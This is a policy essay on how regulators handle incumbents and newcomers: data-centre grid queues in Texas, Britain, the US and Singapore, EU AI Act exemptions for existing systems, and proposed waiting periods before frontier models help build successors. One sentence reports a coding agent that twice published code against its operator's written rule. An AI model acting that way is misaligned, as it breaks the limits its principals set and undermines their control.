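Texas has one of the largest queues for grid connections. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, had connection requests for 438 gigawatts in June 2026, almost 90% of them from data centres, according to Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the total was 474 gigawatts by November, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever served. Thomas Gleeson, who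 chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

### Texas studies its applicants in a batch

Under the old rule, local transmission companies studied each large request individually and sent the results to ERCOT. According to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), the companies often had to repeat studies, and the backlog grew. On 18 June 2026 the commission approved a one-time replacement called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies all qualifying requests of 75 megawatts or more together.

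Batch Zero sorts requests into three groups. Projects in the "base load" group keep their requested capacity without another study. "Studied load" projects share whatever capacity the joint study finds, and all others wait for a later batch.

The main cut-off was 10 July 2026. Data centres that were already drawing power by then counted as base load automatically. Under one of the routes for unfinished projects in the planning guide of ERCOT (2026), the developer needed a complete set of valid studies and had to show by 24 July that it had:

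- bought the land, agreed to buy it, or leased it for at least five years from the date of full operation;
- ordered all equipment that takes 18 months or longer to arrive;
- told its builders to start on the grid connection;
- signed a customer for at least five years, unless it would use the site itself;
- paid for or secured its direct connection costs;
- posted security for any wider grid upgrades, at $50,000 per megawatt where no better estimate existed.

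A developer whose sworn statement turns out to be materially false loses its place, as does one that doesn't answer ERCOT's questions in time.

Much of the argument was about dates, including how recent a developer's studies could be. Lancium, a data-centre developer, wanted one deadline moved from 15 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, and others asked for June or July. Schaper Energy Consulting warned against retroactively disrupting completed studies and agreements. Arushi, who writes an energy newsletter, describes a developer that had 250 megawatts of a project accepted and another 150 megawatts left out. The developer's representative reserved the right to argue later that the rule was retroactive and gave unfair notice.

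An early cut-off stops developers from rushing to qualify, as an early baseline period does for permits, but it also excludes some who had followed the old rules in good faith. ERCOT let developers ask for exceptions, and 41 did. It refused to consider 21 of those requests because they concerned the required study, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*.

In September ERCOT provisionally included 362 requests for 191.8 gigawatts and excluded 373 requests for more than 300 gigawatts. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that some developers were disputing the results. The readiness tests removed about three-fifths of the requested capacity, but the remainder was still roughly double the state's record demand.

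The joint study will have to divide the existing capacity. Each studied project will receive an allocation in megawatts for each of the next six years and have 30 days to sign an agreement. The final plan for new lines isn't due until June 2027, so nobody yet knows how much sooner projects will connect.

### The pause of August 2026

On 3 August, ten days after developers had to post their security, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre request in the queue. He warned that projects could lose access to the grid if they didn't disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT then missed its 7 August deadline for classifying projects and said it wouldn't let data centres start drawing power until it had verified them.

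The pause mainly burdened developers that had committed money but didn't yet have approval to connect. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three exemptions: data centres under construction that already had approval to connect, sites with their own power supply, and places outside ERCOT's grid. ERCOT also asked to continue the stability checks for six projects due to connect in the first quarter of 2027, and possibly for 17 due in the second, so that the delay wouldn't automatically make them lose their connection dates.

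The exemption for private power helps companies that can afford a power station, which startups rarely can. The energy company NRG, for example, plans a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant for a data centre in Texas. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, has conditionally included the project as studied load, according to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process* (2026). The exemption also means that a pause on grid connections doesn't cap compute.

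In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had finished its audit, and the first new permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern, who cites Politico.

By 3 December, 95% of the projects had answered ERCOT's survey, and the audit was due a week later. ERCOT had asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their answers, but only six had said they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Outsiders will therefore struggle to check the results. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium after she takes office on 19 January, which would be the second pause in less than six months. It could also affect developers who passed every test in July.

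### Britain reorders its queue

Great Britain also used to connect projects roughly in the order they had applied, regardless of progress. To change this, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which manages the queue, asked developers in the summer of 2025 for evidence that their projects were ready, such as proof of land rights. Power stations and batteries also had to fit the government's plan for clean electricity. Projects that passed got a confirmed place, while the others lost their fixed dates but could apply again.

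*Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that the queue fell from more than 700 gigawatts to 283. Most of the capacity that lost a fixed date belonged to developers who had opted out of a firm offer. Many of them probably had no definite plan to build soon and had kept their places because it cost them little. The energy regulator, Ofgem, says the wider reforms have brought about 7.8 gigawatts of projects forward by an average of six years.

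NESO had promised a protected connection date to 340 of the projects furthest along, but 210 of them will have their date or connection point changed. Keeping a place in line is worth much less if the date can move, especially in AI, where a year's delay can make a planned model obsolete.

The reordering also did little about data centres, because the test of strategic need was aimed at electricity supply. Offers to large users of electricity rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025, while Britain's peak demand is about 45. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) puts the data-centre total at around 73 gigawatts across about 315 projects, the 40 largest of which account for 43% of it. Ofgem's press statement puts the total at 80 gigawatts or more. Only about 2 gigawatts of data centres are connected today.

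In July 2026 Ofgem therefore proposed a second reform, for data centres alone. The developer of a project of 40 megawatts or more would have to put up security for a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted a connection offer. It would get the security back when the site received power and lose it if the project left the queue early. Developers could leave without paying until the scheme started, according to Mondaq's *Connecting New GB Data Centres*. This gives speculators a good reason to leave before then. But once they have put up the security, they have a reason to hold on to a failing project in the hope of rescuing it, so the scheme also needs a way to remove failing projects from the queue.

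Ofgem has proposed milestones to remove speculative projects from the queue for grid connections. According to techUK's *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026), a developer would have to name a likely user of the computing capacity within six months of receiving a connection offer. Later it would have to prove that it had ordered electrical equipment and had enough money and technical skill. A developer that planned to lease or sell the site would also need a binding customer contract.

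Ofgem dropped a test of the developer's track record because it could have kept newcomers out. techUK, which represents technology companies, supports a fee in principle but considers the proposed level extremely high. The consultation closed in September, and the earliest the rules could take effect is the end of 2026.

The British government is also considering whether to reserve future capacity, or reassign capacity that other projects give up, for projects of national importance, including AI infrastructure. This would help newcomers only if the government didn't give all the capacity to the largest companies.

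### Federal orders in the United States

Texas's main grid is largely outside the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees six other regional grid operators. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered those operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose better ones within 60 days. National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains that the orders generally cover new customers of 50 megawatts or more at a single site, and that FERC was concerned about, among other things, speculative and duplicate requests.

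FERC wants grid operators to handle requests within 90 days, but it did not impose a national rule, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. In Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (2026), FERC commissioner David LaCerte says the agency will dictate solutions if the operators fail to act.

In October FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the largest of the six operators. PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. According to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026), FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. No final federal rule has yet moved existing applicants to a new system.

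### Singapore's calls for capacity

Singapore paused approvals of new data centres in 2019 (Koh, 2026, *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy*). It replaced the pause with occasional competitions for a fixed amount of new capacity, and existing data centres kept running.

The first competition opened in 2022 and awarded 80 megawatts in July 2023 to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. The second opened in December 2025 and offered at least 200 megawatts. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*, applicants had to get at least half their power from approved green sources and earn the top grade of a national efficiency certificate. For every 100 megawatts that reached the computers, a site could use at most 125 megawatts in total, down from 130 in the first competition.

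Officials also considered how much each applicant would invest, how it would use AI to run the site, and what research, training and partnerships it would bring to Singapore. In August 2026 they provisionally awarded 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, each award would power about 36,000 chips.

More than 20 companies had applied, and all four winners already had data centres in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*. Equinix won in both competitions. The criteria didn't formally exclude newcomers, but officials are more likely to believe promises of investment and research from a company with local staff and partners. Keppel, for instance, could cite its own power plants on Jurong Island, where all four sites will be.

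The winners rent space to other companies, so an AI startup could still become a tenant. A new data-centre operator has to wait 18 to 24 months for the government to decide whether to hold another competition. Singapore could have reserved one of the four blocks for an operator without a site there and still awarded it on the same environmental criteria.

### A milestone test at one substation

Suppose a substation has 250 megawatts to spare and a new power line will add more in 2033. Companies A, B and D want to build data centres there. X and Y are developers who hope to find a customer later, and Y has applied for the same project in two other places.

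| Place in queue | Applicant | Megawatts | Equipment ordered | Customer | In order of arrival | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | Yes | Itself | Connects now | Connects now |
| 2 | X | 150 | No | None | Holds capacity | Removed |
| 3 | B | 80 | Yes | Itself | Waits until 2033 | Connects now |
| 4 | Y | 120 | No | None | Waits until 2033 | Removed |
| 5 | D | 50 | Yes | Itself | Waits until 2033 | Connects now |

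If capacity is allocated in order of arrival, A and X take all 250 megawatts, although X may never use its share. The test removes X and Y. A, B and D then use 230 megawatts, leaving 20 for another applicant. D connects years earlier without needing a new line, and A loses nothing.

But the example assumes that D had already ordered its equipment. If D expected to wait until 2033, it would have had no reason to buy transformers in 2026. A test that required D to have bought them by a past date would remove D along with X. A regulator can avoid this by counting the deadline back from the connection date, as Ofgem proposes for its later milestones. If X leaves and D gets an earlier connection date, D should also get a few months to place its orders.

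If developers could sell their places, X could sell 50 megawatts to D before the test. D would get the same connection but would have to pay X for capacity that X had never used.

### Comparing the tools

A deposit works by making a place expensive for a developer who probably won't build. Suppose a 100-megawatt connection is worth £100 million to a developer who builds, and the developer loses a fee of F million pounds if it doesn't. With a probability p of building, the place is worth keeping if:

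p × 100 > (1 − p) × F

At Ofgem's lowest proposed fee, F is £23.75 million, so a developer with less than about a 19% chance of building should leave. At the highest fee, £71.25 million, the threshold is about 42%. The higher fee would remove more speculators, but also some serious projects whose financing was still uncertain. The Texan figure is far lower, at $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for 100 megawatts, and is security for grid upgrades rather than a penalty for leaving.

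Even a refundable deposit costs newcomers more. ERCOT accepts a company's own guarantee only if the company or its parent has an investment-grade credit rating. Suppose A can arrange a guarantee for 1% a year, while D has to borrow the money at 10%. The lowest British fee for 100 megawatts would then cost A about £240,000 a year and D about £2.4 million. A regulator could reduce the gap by letting small companies pay in stages as they reach milestones.

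Milestones test progress more directly than deposits do, and they can remove a developer rich enough to ignore a deposit. But they also need staff to check documents, and some tests can shut newcomers out. A developer that leases to A can easily show a five-year customer contract, but a startup like D may not be able to promise five years of rent. D could more easily pass a test based on land and equipment.

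Expiry dates, such as Texas's 30-day limit for signing an agreement, stop a developer from meeting one test and then waiting indefinitely. A softer method is to charge for unused capacity. BTW Media reports that Texas is preparing a rule that would make large customers start paying transmission charges once capacity is available, even if their sites aren't operating yet. A developer could then keep its place through a short delay, but would keep losing money if it had no plans to use the capacity.

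Interruptible connections may let a newcomer in without removing anyone, because a grid is usually full for only part of the year. Suppose D wants 60 megawatts but the substation has only 20 to spare during its 200 busiest hours. If D agreed to cut its use to 20 megawatts in those hours, it would lose only about 1.5% of its electricity over the year. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports that FERC has ordered PJM to offer services of this kind to customers next to a power plant.

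A training run can save its progress and stop for a few hours, but customers expect answers at any time. During those hours, A could send customers' requests to another data centre, while D, with only one site, would have to turn them away or rent capacity elsewhere.

Scoring by public benefit, as in Singapore, lets a government choose the projects it wants instead of only removing the weakest. This is manageable with 20 applications and four winners, but officials in Texas would have had to compare 735 requests, many from developers who couldn't yet say who would use the site. A grid operator with a long queue could first use deposits and milestones, then score the remaining projects only if their total demand still exceeded the available power.

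## Changing the rules for AI systems already in use

Even after company D has chips, permits and a grid connection, it has to meet the rules for new AI systems before it can sell one. Company A's older system may be exempt from those rules. Lawmakers often exempt existing products when they tighten a standard, because replacing them is expensive and customers may depend on them. This exemption is also a form of grandfathering, but A keeps a permission rather than an amount of compute.

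### Old systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has several exemptions of this kind, and the EU changed some of their dates in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the current exemptions.

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Providers of later models had to comply from launch.

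The rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the amending proposal published by the Council of the EU. A high-risk system that is already on the market when its rules start is exempt indefinitely unless its design changes significantly.

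Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and asylum, have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were in service before 2 August 2027. Governments need time to renegotiate contracts, but asylum seekers subject to an older system can't switch to a provider with a newer one.

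None of these exemptions applies to the Act's outright bans. Two new bans, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 for both old and new systems.

The same day, a short exemption ended for systems that generate text, images, audio or video. New systems had to mark their output as AI-made from 2 August 2026, but those already on the market had four more months. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* describes the original plan, which allowed six months, and says the Commission wanted to avoid distorting competition between established companies and newcomers. Adding marks to a finished product is harder than building them in, so some extra time was fair, though newcomers still had to comply first. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the extra time didn't apply to other transparency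 duties, such as labelling deepfakes. The law firm Cobalt says nobody has to go back and mark content that was in circulation before 2 August.

Suppose A launched a general-purpose model, a chatbot and a hiring tool in July 2025. D launches its own model and chatbot in September 2026 and a hiring tool in January 2028.

| Rules | When A must comply | When D must comply | A's advantage over D |
|---|---|---|---|
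| General-purpose models | 2 August 2027 | September 2026 | 11 months |
| Marking of AI output | 2 December 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |
| Hiring tool for private employers | After a significant design change | January 2028 | No end date |
| Hiring tool for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | January 2028 | 2 years and 7 months |

A's advantage in general-purpose models would have been smaller if D had launched a year earlier. The Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026, so D would have had duties but could not have been fined during its first 11 months.

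When the EU postponed the start of its high-risk rules by 16 months, it also exempted every hiring or credit-scoring system that companies launch during the delay. A company with a half-finished tool now has a reason to launch it by 1 December 2027 and then leave its design unchanged. Agent Liability EU reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole". The best defence of the delay is that the technical standards companies need weren't ready, which justifies a later start but not a permanent exemption.

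### What counts as a change

The Act's preamble treats a significant design change as equivalent to a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A system that predates the rules never had such an assessment, so A and the regulator have nothing to compare a new version with.

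Selling a system to new customers doesn't end its exemption. When the Commission proposed the amendments in 2025, it explained that if one copy was sold before the deadline, later copies of the same unchanged design are also exempt.

For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count everything a provider does after the main pretraining run as work on the same model. Company A could therefore improve its old model through reinforcement learning and keep the 2027 deadline, while a new pretraining run would create a new model with immediate duties. Another company that modifies A's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For the earlier example of a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 8 × 10²⁴. A numerical threshold is easier to apply than the word "significant", but a small amount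 of training can sometimes add a dangerous ability.

### Old power plants under New Source Review

American air-pollution law has had a modification trigger since 1977. In the 1970s Congress set strict standards for new power plants and left most existing ones alone. But under a programme called New Source Review, an old plant has to install modern pollution controls if its owner makes a major modification, beyond routine maintenance, that significantly raises emissions.

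Many old plants stayed open for decades. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported that fossil-fuel units dating from 1978 or earlier had produced 45% of fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. They emitted more than three and a half times as much sulphur dioxide per megawatt-hour as newer units. The exemption is one possible reason they survived. Another is that a plant that has paid off its loans is cheap to run.

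Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) studied 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983 and estimated that stricter rules for new plants had made the utilities' equipment about three years older on average. They found no statistically significant effect of this ageing on emissions. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found that owners invested less in plants at risk of losing their exemption when the government enforced the rules more strictly, but found no clear change in fuel efficiency. The evidence that the trigger discourages investment in old plants thus seems stronger than the evidence that it increases air pollution.

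Owners and regulators also fought over what counted as a modification. Duke Energy replaced boiler parts so that old units could run for more hours. It argued that hourly emissions hadn't risen, while the government pointed to the annual total. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that the EPA didn't have to use the hourly figure. An old AI system could also be used more without being redesigned. If A's hiring tool screened four times as many applicants with the same design, any bias in it would affect four times as many people. This wouldn't end the exemption under the AI Act, which depends on whether the design changes.

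In 2003 the EPA tried to replace case-by-case disputes with a fixed cost threshold. The rule would have let owners replace parts worth up to 20% of a unit's replacement cost in one project without triggering the review, as long as the unit's basic design stayed the same. Five such projects could have renewed the entire unit. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006.

The comparison fits some AI systems better than others. Few developers of leading models would keep an old one just to avoid new rules. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT about two years after launching the model. A hiring tool or a medical device can stay in use much longer. Software also doesn't wear out, and copying it costs almost nothing.

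### End dates, triggers and gradual tightening

Suppose full compliance would cost A €600,000 a year, and a better version of its hiring tool would earn an extra €400,000 a year. If A had to comply either way, it would make the improvement. Under a modification trigger, the improvement would end A's exemption and leave it €200,000 a year worse off, so A would keep the old version indefinitely.

With a fixed end date two years away, A waits until then to make the improvement. This is better than a trigger alone, and D knows when its disadvantage will end. But a single deadline gives A one date to lobby against.

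A regulator could also tighten the rules gradually. If the old tool had to meet half the requirements now and the rest in two years, A would already be paying €300,000 a year. Improving the tool now would cost another €300,000, less than the €400,000 the improvement would bring in, so A wouldn't wait. The regulator would have to decide which duties come first, and could start with incident reporting and human oversight, which rarely require a new design, and leave the technical requirements until later.

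It is probably best to impose some duties on every system early and set a fixed end date for the rest of the exemption. Security fixes shouldn't end an exemption early, because operators would then have to choose between fixing a system and avoiding the cost of compliance. A large increase in the number of people the system affects should end the exemption early.

### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

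A model can have large effects before it reaches the market, especially if its developer uses it to build the next one. The AI Act mostly doesn't cover this work, because it excludes research and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. According to Business Standard, the American state laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't limit how quickly models can improve themselves.

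Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that, for the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his reasoning that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

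A fixed wait has a practical advantage because counting days is much easier than judging whether a model can safely help train its successor. Developers have no common method for making that judgment.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of the legal wait and the 14-day wait. The figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the legal wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

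| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the postponement, which is why a 14-day wait can achieve more than a six-week delay.

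Lifland supports the legal wait but wants a longer one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI begins rapidly improving its own successors, reaching a critical level of capability will take six more generations of Claude. Six waits would then total at most 84 days. The promise may be more useful as practice for a longer wait than as a way to slow development.

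Compliance is also hard to check. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety. Its author runs coding agents under written rules, and one agent twice published code in violation of a rule. Instead of relying on instructions, a developer could keep a new model off the clusters used for capabilities research. Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so it can evidently control this kind of use. Dean and Larsen suggest that their audited compute disclosures could also be used to verify that a developer has waited.

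### Models already in internal use

A law requiring a wait would need a rule for models that are already helping with research when it takes effect. Neither Amodei's proposed rule, as Lifland quotes it, nor Anthropic's promise, as Häggström quotes it, addresses such models. Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, so it could presumably use a model it finished long ago without waiting.

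Suppose a 90-day wait becomes law on 1 July 2027. Developer A finished a model on 1 June and already uses it for research, while developer D finishes an equally capable one on 15 July. If the law counts from the end of training, A has to stop using its model until 30 August and D has to wait until 13 October. If the law exempts models already in use, A never has to stop, and every developer has a reason to finish a model and start using it before July. If no wait can start before 1 July, A has to stop until 29 September, which disrupts research already under way but removes most of the reward for rushing.

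Counting from the end of training seems the fairest of these. It applies the same 90 days to A and D and lets the models in use longest carry on. It gives developers less reason to rush than a full exemption does, though A would still gain from any research it did before 1 July.

Amodei would apply the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the effect also depends on which models the new one is compared with. If the comparison is with the best model in the industry, D wouldn't have to wait, since its model only equals A's. The leader would then wait while its rivals caught up. If the comparison is with the developer's own earlier models, D would have to wait to use an ability that A may already be using.

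Developers could also avoid the threshold by improving a model in small steps. If a 10% gain on some agreed measure triggered the wait, ten updates of 9% each would make the model almost 2.4 times as capable without triggering it. A regulator should therefore compare each version with the last one that completed a wait.

### Caps on the amount of AI in use

Rules like these determine whether a company may use a system, or when it may start, but they don't limit how much the company may use it. If D's hiring tool complies with the AI Act, it can screen any number of applicants.

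No government appears to have capped the total amount of general-purpose AI in use, whether measured in tokens, chip-hours or running copies. Bornstein and Bedi's inference quotas and Plan A's robot permits are only proposals.

Driverless taxis offer a small precedent. In August 2023, after one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The limit applied only to Cruise, so its competitor Waymo could keep its whole fleet on the road. Two months later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits after another of its cars dragged a pedestrian.
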